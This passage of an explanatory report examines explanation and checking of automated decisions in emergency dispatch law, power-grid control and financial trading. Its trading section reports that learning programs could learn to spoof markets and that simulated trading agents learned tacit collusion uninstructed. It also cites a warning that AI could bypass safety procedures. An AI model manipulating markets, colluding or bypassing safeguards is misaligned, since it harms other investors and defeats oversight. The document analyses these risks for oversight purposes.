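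Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The problem in Copenhagen was closer to the opposite of automation bias, since dispatchers gave correct alerts too little weight. The article also makes it harder for an emergency service to adopt a policy of obeying every alert. The service would have to reconcile that policy with the dispatcher's ability to override the system, even if its figures showed that overrides led to more deaths.

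Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. They must also tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Callers in Copenhagen did not know that a system was involved. A separate training duty covers AI systems in general, but the 2026 amendments weakened it. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they need only take measures to support it. The stricter training duty for high-risk systems will therefore matter more for dispatchers.

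None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch (previously 2 August 2026) |
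| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in service |

A system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If Copenhagen still uses its 2020 software and does not change the design significantly, the service could have until then to comply. A similar new system that enters service in 2028 would have to comply from the start. The standards meant to show developers how to comply are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality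 management.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation under Article 86, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

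It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has apparently applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as "high-risk". Until December 2027, an emergency service could therefore argue that its software is not legally high-risk and that the right does not cover it.

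Even then, the daughter whose father received no ambulance might get less of an explanation than she hoped for. The right belongs to the person "subject to" the decision, and a court might have to decide whether that includes a relative who made the call. With software like Copenhagen's, the service could also argue that the dispatcher did not base the decision on the software's output, because no alert appeared. If the dispatcher had seen an alert and ignored it, the decision would have gone against the output. Even if the right did apply, the service might truthfully answer that the software raised no alert and the dispatcher understood that her father was breathing normally. That would describe the software's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the software raised no alert. Article 86 also excludes AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure,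 such as the electricity supply.

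## Power dispatch: prices that explain and learned controllers that do not

Grid operators have long used a calculation called economic dispatch to decide which power plants should run and how much each should generate. It also produces prices that show why an expensive plant is running. Learned controllers can do similar work faster, or attempt work that is too complex for the standard calculation, but they do not normally produce those prices. An operator can still often check a controller's proposal against the physical limits of the grid without knowing the reasons for it.

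### Two power plants and a line

A grid operator looks for the cheapest set of outputs that meets demand, keeps every generator within its limits and overloads no line. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW). A distant plant generates power for $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it to the town can carry only 100 MW. The town's own plant costs $50 per megawatt-hour. If x is the distant plant's output, y is the town plant's output, and either plant could supply the whole town, the problem is:

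minimise 20x + 50y
subject to x + y = 150, 0 ≤ x ≤ 100, y ≥ 0

The operator fills the line with cheap power and generates the rest locally, so x is 100 MW and y is 50 MW. The cost is 100 × $20 + 50 × $50, or $4,500 an hour. If the line could carry 101 MW, the cost would fall to 101 × $20 + 49 × $50, or $4,470. A limit's shadow price is the amount the operator would save each hour if the limit were one unit looser, so the line's shadow price is $30.

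Suppose a councillor asks why the town's expensive plant is running when the cheap one has spare capacity. The operator can answer that the line is full, and that one more megawatt of line capacity would save $30 an hour. This counterfactual explanation is faithful because it comes from the same calculation as the decision. It is also specific, because a shadow price identifies the limit responsible, whereas in ACAS X "this advice has the lowest expected cost" is true of every recommendation. If the line could carry 200 MW, its shadow price would be zero, and the operator would know to look for another reason.

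The $30 figure holds only for the next 50 MW of capacity. Beyond that, the town's plant would be off, so a bigger line would save nothing. The price also doesn't explain why engineers rated the line at 100 MW. On a national grid, power spreads over every available route and many lines can be full at once, so an operator may need several prices to explain one plant's output.

### Neural networks that estimate the answer

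Real dispatch also has to keep voltages within limits, which makes the equations harder to solve. A neural network trained on solved cases can estimate the answer almost instantly, but it may give only the plants' outputs, without the prices. Its answer can also break the limits. In the example, it might propose 103 MW from the distant plant and 47 MW from the town's. That would cost $4,410, which is below the true minimum only because it overloads the line.

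*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) measured how bad such errors can get. The researchers rewrote trained neural networks as equations so that a solver could search for the worst violation over the whole range of inputs. The networks performed satisfactorily on average in the test cases, but their worst violations could be substantial. In 18 of 35 evaluations, the generator that broke its limits most was the one that makes up any difference between predicted generation and demand. Small errors in the network's other predictions can add up at that generator.

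*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trained networks with a penalty for their worst possible violations of operating limits. In one of the two designs it tested, the penalty cut the worst violations of generators' power limits by at least 55% and the worst voltage violations to at most a tenth of the nominal voltage. The remaining violations are still too large for an operator to accept the networks' answers unchecked. Without the penalty, the calculated bounds on some violations became so loose that verification was impractical. Developers who want to verify a network may therefore need to plan for it before training.

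### Checking a proposal without an explanation

A network does not have to be right every time if somebody checks each proposal before using it. Suppose it proposes 90 MW from the distant plant and 60 MW from the town's plant. This proposal is physically acceptable because the total is 150 MW and the line is not overloaded, and it costs $4,800 an hour.

The operator can also work out how much money the proposal could be wasting. Because the town's plant supplies whatever the distant one does not, any valid plan costs:

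20x + 50(150 − x) = 7,500 − 30x

The line limits x to 100, so no valid plan can cost less than $4,500 an hour, and the proposed plan wastes at most $300 an hour. The 30 in the formula is the shadow price. Operators can use shadow prices the same way on a large grid, and even rough ones can give a valid bound. If the operator overestimated the line's price at $35, the formula would give a lower bound of 7,500 − 35 × 100, or $4,000, and the operator would know only that the plan wastes at most $800 an hour. The full voltage equations make such bounds harder to calculate and often looser.

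A decision is checkable if someone can show that it is acceptable by comparing it with known limits and costs. It is explained if someone knows why the system chose it over the alternatives. The proposal to generate 90 MW and 60 MW is checkable but unexplained, because nobody knows why the network left 10 MW of the line's capacity unused. The network may have learned that the line overheats on hot afternoons, or it may be inaccurate. The operator can safely use the proposal either way, but an engineer who wants to improve the network or correct the line's rating needs to know which of these is true.

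Like a guard, the check still works after engineers retrain the network.

### Learned agents that switch lines

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by rerouting power. Lines meet at substations, where switches connect them to metal bars called busbars. Splitting the busbars, or moving a line from one to another, changes the paths that power takes. This costs far less than running an expensive plant, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the size of the grid. A switch is also either open or closed, so its setting can't be adjusted by one megawatt to calculate an ordinary shadow price.

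RTE, the French transmission operator, and its partners launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to find programs to handle this problem. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes switching as an underused source of flexibility that nobody could yet optimise at scale. Entrants' programs had to keep a simulated grid running as demand and generation changed. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the grid had 20 lines and 5 generators in 2019, and 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020.

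*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several kinds of controller on the small grid from the first contest. Each run could last up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. DQN and PPO are common reinforcement-learning methods. Tree search, which the game-playing program AlphaZero also uses, simulates sequences of actions before choosing one.

| Controller | Average share of the run survived |
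| --- | --- |
| Basic DQN | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, adjusting generators | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, after first imitating a brute-force search | 51.2% |
| Improved PPO with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search, scored on line loads and disconnected lines | 92.8% |
| Tree search, scored only on whether the grid stayed up | 98.4% |

The grid failed after about seven hours on average under the basic DQN agent, compared with nearly three days with no controller.

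The best result, 98.4%, is the average share of time survived, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. If the runs that failed did so halfway through on average, about 3% of four-week runs ended in failure, or one failure every two and a half years. The figure is also an average of the best results from four training runs, which makes the method look better than it is. On the other hand, a grid that fails within three days when left alone is under far more strain than a real one. The result shows that tree search works well on this small grid, but we can't infer from it how often the method would fail on a national one.

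Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough. At its best, tree search without learned guidance survived an average of 7,220 steps, almost as many as the original guided version's 7,250. Programs based on rules and brute-force search, with no reinforcement learning, had also finished in the top three of several contests. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) adds that developers often adjusted their methods to fit a particular contest, so a good score may not carry over to another grid.

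Zetto and colleagues say operators will adopt such agents only if the agents' decisions are interpretable, and they suggest using SHAP or LIME. These methods could show which line loads most influenced a choice, but an operator probably cares more about what will happen if they reject it. Tree search already produces that information, so it could support a message such as "without this switch, the northern line overloads in 20 minutes", which the operator could check in a separate simulator.

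### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions that relies on checking. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the grid where new solar parks have strained the lines. TenneT calls it AI, but it uses search and optimisation instead of a neural network. It runs the evening before, when operators can wait about an hour for an answer:

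1. A fast, approximate calculation estimates the power flows for every permitted combination of switches at each time of day.
2. The tool discards combinations that would overload lines, and favours those that remain safe for many hours.
3. It builds plans for the whole day, using many random weightings of goals such as low line loads and few switching actions.
4. It selects 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another.
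5. The simulator that operators already use recalculates each plan in full, including what would happen if any single part of the grid failed.

Operators then compare the plans in a table showing the highest line load at each time of day and the amount of switching required. A plan is on the list partly because a random weighting favoured it, but telling the operator this would be useless. The operator needs to know whether the plan is safe and how it compares with the others, which the table and simulator show.

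Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that operators are less likely to trust a tool too much or too little if it gives them evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They describe AI support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy" and say that GridOptions should stay under full human control until it has proved sufficiently reliable, robust and explainable. Staff from TenneT and RTE contributed to the paper.

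*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Their score for completing set tasks was 90 out of 100, but their trust score was only 69.2, which the researchers call moderate. The operators differed in how much transparency they felt they needed. Usability scored 91.7, but only three operators rated it, and the researchers had chosen two of them because they did well on the tasks.

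The study included no poor plans, so it could not show whether operators would reject one. It also did not measure how often they refused good plans that they could not understand, and there seems to be no published count of such refusals in any control room. *Facilitating AI and System Operator Synergy* (2024) calls explainability the key to overcoming operators' reluctance to adopt AI demand forecasts. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing operators who receive explanations with those who receive only the results of a safety check.

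### When a check is not enough

A plan can pass every check and still fail if the grid enters a cascade. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Operators guard against this by checking that the grid would survive the loss of any single component. In a grid with 1,000 components, that takes 1,000 simulations, but checking every pair takes 499,500. At one simulation a second, the single failures take about 17 minutes and the pairs nearly six days. Running simulations in parallel can shorten this, but longer sequences of failures soon become too numerous to check.

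The check may also leave out some ways a grid can fail. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, reviewed software for optimising switching and found none that handled line loads, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. The products were still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support.

Wrong forecasts can undermine a check too. Suppose clouds cut the output of the town's rooftop solar panels, so the town needs 180 MW from the grid instead of 150 MW. If the operator has prepared the town's plant to supply only 60 MW, the two plants can deliver 160 MW between them, leaving the town 20 MW short. The plan passed the check because both used the same forecast. Testing the plan against a range of forecasts would have revealed the danger, but it would have taken more computing time and probably meant keeping more generating capacity on standby.

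Bad measurements cause a similar problem. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that missing and incorrect data are common on real grids, and that changes to the data too small for a person to notice can mislead a learned model. Like the guard for a self-driving car, a check needs its own source of data to catch the resulting mistakes.

Sometimes a person has no time to check anything. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued its most serious level of alert about large computing loads such as AI data centres. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some events more than 1,000 MW of demand disappeared within seconds. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), such changes leave "little or no room" for a real-time response. The alert concerned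 AI companies as electricity customers, not AI in control rooms, but it shows how little time a controller may have.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that produces recommendations in under three seconds and leaves the final decision to the operator. This works for congestion, which operators usually anticipate. After a sudden loss of 1,000 MW, the operator would not have time to read the recommendations, however quickly the assistant produced them. A learned controller that responded to such a loss would have to act without human approval, so its developer would need to verify it in advance for the whole range of conditions or put an automatic guard around it.

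### What operators and agencies want from AI

Grid operators have mostly described AI as a tool for advising staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, says that machine learning can give staff real-time recommendations and help them make faster, better-informed decisions. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools for the same purpose.

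Security agencies have been more cautious. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the FBI, the National Security Agency and foreign partners. The guidance covers the systems that run essential services. CISA warns that AI models can drift away from the process they represent and that AI could bypass safety procedures. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, a security company executive said the guidance urges caution about relying on language models for safety decisions because they are unpredictable and hard to explain.

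Language models may be easier to check when a separate program does the calculations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's request into commands for a grid simulator and summarise the results. It lists traceability and human oversight among the requirements. An engineer can check the summary against the simulator's output, but would find it harder to notice that the agents had not simulated an important outage.

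Checks also matter to the companies that pay for a decision. European transmission operators share the cost of relieving congestion, which can reach billions of euros a year in some countries. PowSyBl's *Operational applications* says that the project's open-source optimiser lets any operator confirm that the software follows the agreed method and repeat the calculation. Operators could also rerun a published neural network, but they would only get the same unexplained answer. To challenge the bill, they would need a bound on how much cheaper another plan could have been.

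Many US utilities may not have the records for such a check. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI, and cites an expert who thinks most utilities could not trace what a system had read, what it had done and why. Better record-keeping could supply the first two. An investigator could then rerun the safety check and establish whether a decision was acceptable on the information available at the time, even if nobody could explain why the system made it.

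## Financial trading: limits and stop controls in place of explanations

Securities firms, like careful grid operators, check automated decisions against limits before they take effect. A trading program can place more than a thousand orders a second, so software has to do most of the checking. US and EU rules require firms to block orders that are too large or badly priced, and EU rules also require firms to test their trading programs and be able to stop them. Firms can meet these requirements without knowing the reason for any particular trade. Expensive failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, both involving conventional software, show what such controls can do and what happens without them.

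### Knight Capital: old code on one server

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out how the failure developed:

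1. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which included a counter that stopped it sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
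4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the eighth.

On 1 August 2012 the setting triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. SMARS sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

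From about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about SMARS with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But the account combined positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen did not display the account's limit.

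Engineers looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers started running Power Peg too. A correct explanation would have prevented this mistake, but Knight could have disconnected SMARS without one. The SEC faulted the firm for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

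The SEC describes several simple precautions that could have prevented the failure, including having a second person check the installation, monitoring the emails, and retesting Power Peg in 2005. Each would have caught this particular fault, but a limit on the firm's total position would have worked whatever the fault was. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately.

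### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares in a single basket. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for its quantity in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains why the trader did not notice the error. The trader checked only one of the fields that should have displayed the basket's value. Because a data feed was unavailable, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

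A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down. A final box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

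The orders went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. The FCA's figures account for the whole basket:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
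| Sold before cancellation, across 283 of the orders | | $1.4 billion |

An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trader found the mistake after about ten minutes, when a risk display showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one. Monitoring staff had not raised the alarm. One team was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

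The trader had explanations, since each of the 711 warnings included a reason. Most concerned individual shares, and the one about the basket's total value contained only a notice that the value could not be found. A clearer message might have helped, but the trader accepted the final box even though it displayed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one.

The FCA concludes that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London basket was 111 times that size. The two regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in total.

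### The controls that firms must have

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. The EU's detailed requirements are in RTS 6, a regulation that supplements MiFID II, the main EU law on securities markets. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), advises national supervisors on applying these requirements.

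| Control | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits before trading | Block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates | Limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages, and how often a strategy can repeat |
| Testing | No detailed list, but the SEC treated Knight's lack of checks on new code as a breach | Test before use and after any material change, including at twice the highest volume of the past six months |
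| Stopping | Have procedures for responding to serious incidents | Monitor trading in real time and be able to halt an algorithm |
| Records | Keep a written description of the controls | Document tests, and date, approve and record material changes |
| Annual review | Review the controls, with certification by the chief executive | Assess and validate the algorithms and controls, with approval by senior management |

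Where a firm applies a limit matters as much as the number it chooses. Suppose a customer wants to buy 10,000 shares, and the router splits the order into child orders of 100 shares each. A limit of 500 shares per child order would not stop a faulty router from sending 10,000 child orders and buying a million shares. A check on the running total would stop it after the hundredth child order. ESMA says that limits on child orders alone are not enough, and that firms should also check the cumulative total in case an algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Knight's router got stuck in such a loop in 2012.

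ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory and strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds. It suggests that overriding a soft block should require an active step, such as re-entering the order details. Re-entry is better than a single click, but a trader who typed 58 million into the wrong field could easily repeat the mistake. Asking for the total value in dollars would be more likely to expose it.

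Firms also have to test how their systems work together. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following a trade from one to the next. ESMA says firms should consider new tests for a program that uses machine learning after changes such as retraining. It warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

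A firm can complete an annual review of its controls and still miss a serious risk. Knight's first review under the market access rule mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that specific problem but did not consider whether it could block erroneous orders more generally. Its chief executive then signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

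### How far limits can cap a loss

Suppose a firm lets a neural network trade shares but limits its holdings to $20 million. If the shares fall 10% before staff can sell them, the firm loses at most $2 million, whatever led the network to buy them. As with the delivery drone's guard, engineers can retrain the network without redoing this calculation. This is useful because market conditions change too much for past tests to establish a very low failure rate.

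A limit on holdings does not cap the losses from repeated trading, though. If the network keeps buying and selling the full $20 million, and each round trip costs 0.1%, the firm loses $20,000 each time, or $20 million after a thousand round trips. So the firm also needs a limit on round trips or accumulated losses. Knight had an automatic shutdown based on losses for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for SMARS.

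One firm's limits also do little about other firms' trading. If 50 firms use similar models, each could sell $20 million of the same shares without breaching its own limit, and together they would sell $1 billion. ESMA recommends that, where feasible, firms measure how their own orders affect the market during the day and adjust their limits accordingly. But a firm that sees prices falling may not know whether others are about to sell for the same reason.

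### When a control stops a legitimate order

In May 2018 an exchange's size limit blocked a legitimate Citigroup trade, and Citigroup bore the cost. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted to move a position from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, with the two orders cancelling out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million per-order limit.

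Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, without a matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked as intended, but Citigroup's software did not check orders against it or show staff that the purchase and the sale belonged together.

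Stopping a trade is therefore not always safe. Blocking one of two orders that offset each other can leave a firm exposed to price changes, as can blocking a hedge, a trade that offsets an existing risk. The Citigroup trader in 2022 was selling shares to hedge a position the firm had just taken on for a client. If a control had wrongly delayed the intended $58 million sale while prices fell by 2%, the firm would have lost about $1.2 million. The firm lost $48 million by letting the wrong order through, about as much as it would have lost from 40 such delays.

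Stopping trades can also harm people outside the firm. A client whose order is waiting may lose money by getting a worse price, unless the firm guaranteed the price or has to compensate the client. If a control stops a firm that regularly offers to buy and sell, other investors may have to trade on worse terms. When an exchange halts trading in a share, everyone who wants to trade it has to wait.

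False stops also give firms a reason to loosen their controls. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made prices more volatile, the firm raised that threshold to 15%. This was a reasonable response to unusual conditions, but nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the 2022 incident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

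A $4 billion limit is easy to justify for a desk that means to sell $58 million, because it will rarely block a legitimate order. Tighter limits are harder to set. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers, but that count does not distinguish mistakes from legitimate orders. A firm would also need to record which blocked orders staff later approved and what the delays cost.

### Manipulation and intent

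Limits do not help much against trades that are harmful because of their purpose. Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 shares cheaply. The trader offers to sell 10,000 shares just above the current price, with no intention of selling them. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The trader then buys the 100 shares and cancels the large order. This is called spoofing, and every order could be within the firm's limits.

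Honest traders also cancel large orders, such as when news changes what a share is worth. US commodities law therefore defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it. The trader Michael Coscia received the first criminal conviction for spoofing in 2015. The programmer who had written the software to Coscia's instructions testified at his trial.

If a program learned to spoof by trial and error, there might be no such instructions, because its developers may have trained it only to make money. An explanation of the network could show that it placed large orders to move the price, but not whether anyone at the firm wanted it to. Prosecutors would need evidence about people, such as an email showing that managers had noticed the pattern and left the program running.

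An investigator could still learn a lot by rerunning the recorded trades under changed conditions, as with the armed drone's stored images. If the program placed large sell orders only when it was also trying to buy, that would be strong evidence of the orders' purpose. But the investigator would first have to know which program to test. ESMA says that supervisors must be able to link abusive trading to a particular strategy, which is difficult when a firm runs many algorithms at once.

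Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by defining offences in terms of their effects. Under the EU's market abuse rules, orders that give other traders false or misleading signals can count as manipulation without proof of intent. Breaches of the rules on controls are even easier to prove. The SEC had to show only that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that anyone had meant to disrupt the market.

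### Programs that learn not to compete

Learning programs might also harm a market by trading too little. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and for simplicity both pay the final price:

| Shares each trader buys | Final price | Profit for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 and 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 and $16,000 |
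| 3,000 and 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 and $18,000 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

The first row is the competitive result, because neither trader can gain by changing only their own order. Both would do better by holding back, as in the second row, but each is then tempted to buy more, as in the third. If they trade repeatedly, each can discourage this by returning to 4,000 shares for a while when the price rises above $106, which suggests that the other has bought more than 3,000. When both hold back, the price also ends up further from the share's real value, so other investors get poorer information.

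The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading programs would learn to hold back without being instructed to. They replaced the informed traders in a theoretical market with programs that learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, but they still made higher profits than they would have made by competing.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways this happened. When there was little random trading to obscure what others were doing, the programs could learn to punish each other much as the two traders do. When prices were noisier, a flaw in how the programs learned had a similar effect. A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck tended to avoid large orders afterwards, so it never learned that they were usually profitable. If good luck made a program overestimate large orders, it kept placing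 them and eventually corrected its estimate. Because the programs shared this bias, they all became too cautious, and they all profited.

A regulator would need to know which of these was happening before choosing a remedy. An investigator with copies of the programs could find out by forcing one to place a large order and seeing whether the others retaliated. If they did not, the regulator might do better to change how firms train their programs than to look for a secret understanding. Competition law would be hard to apply in either case, because it usually depends on an agreement. Limits on order size would not help, because these programs place smaller orders than they would if they were competing.

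The simulations show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. Real markets have more participants, their conditions keep changing, and firms use different methods. But firms that buy similar models from the same supplier could share a learning flaw.

### Rules for models, and the case for exemptions

Banks also use models to approve loans and estimate how much capital they need. Supervisors have long expected banks to understand these models, under rules on "model risk", the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, considered whether complex AI can meet such rules. It reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Few mentioned explainability directly, but many implied it, for example by requiring independent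 experts to judge whether a model's design was sound.

The guidelines require more scrutiny of riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to count as riskier, so the demand for explanation is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain. Methods such as SHAP and LIME help only partly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that these methods can misrepresent a model's decision, that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

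They suggest asking developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones. If the complex model performs clearly and significantly better, supervisors could let a bank use it even if it does not fully meet the standard for explainability. The bank would then need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model's outputs remain consistent, human oversight, and circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

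This is close to the argument for special justification, since the bank would provide other evidence in place of an explanation. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would restrict the exemption to models whose "explainability gap is limited". That could exclude the large neural networks that most need it, and without an accepted way to measure explanations, supervisors would struggle to judge the size of the gap. It is also harder to show that a model performs better in trading than in routine decisions with plenty of past cases, because a trading model can do well for years and fail in the next crisis.

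Regulators are more cautious about models that set a bank's minimum capital, because a bank benefits if its model underestimates risk. One compromise is a floor set as a percentage of the capital that a standard formula requires. Suppose the formula requires £100 million and the bank's neural network estimates £60 million. With a floor of 80%, the bank would have to hold £80 million. Like a trading limit, the floor restricts the damage from a wrong estimate but doesn't explain how the model produced it.

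### What regulators asked for in 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies relaxed their approach by replacing SR 11-7, the guidance US banks had followed since 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate, with comparison against other models as an alternative. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices.

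At the same time, *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew a 2021 handbook that contained a more specific expectation. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook called for a judgement on whether hard-to-evaluate models were explainable enough for their use.

The new guidance covers conventional statistical models and many kinds of machine learning, but it excludes generative AI, such as language models, and "agentic" AI. The footnote excluding them does not define "agentic", so a bank might argue that a learning program that trades by itself falls outside the guidance. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, a category that would probably have included a router like SMARS.

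The OCC announced plans to ask banks about their use of AI. A separate OCC framework (2026) sets out how its examiners should evaluate what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agentic systems and their use in market activities. It covers human oversight, testing, documentation and auditability. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which excluded agentic AI.

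British regulators have relied mainly on general principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles for banks treat a lack of explainability as one source of model complexity, and so as a reason for closer scrutiny. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. The FCA has also joined an international project to build tools that explain banks' models to supervisors, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025). By October 2026, banking regulators were increasing efforts to contain AI risks, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

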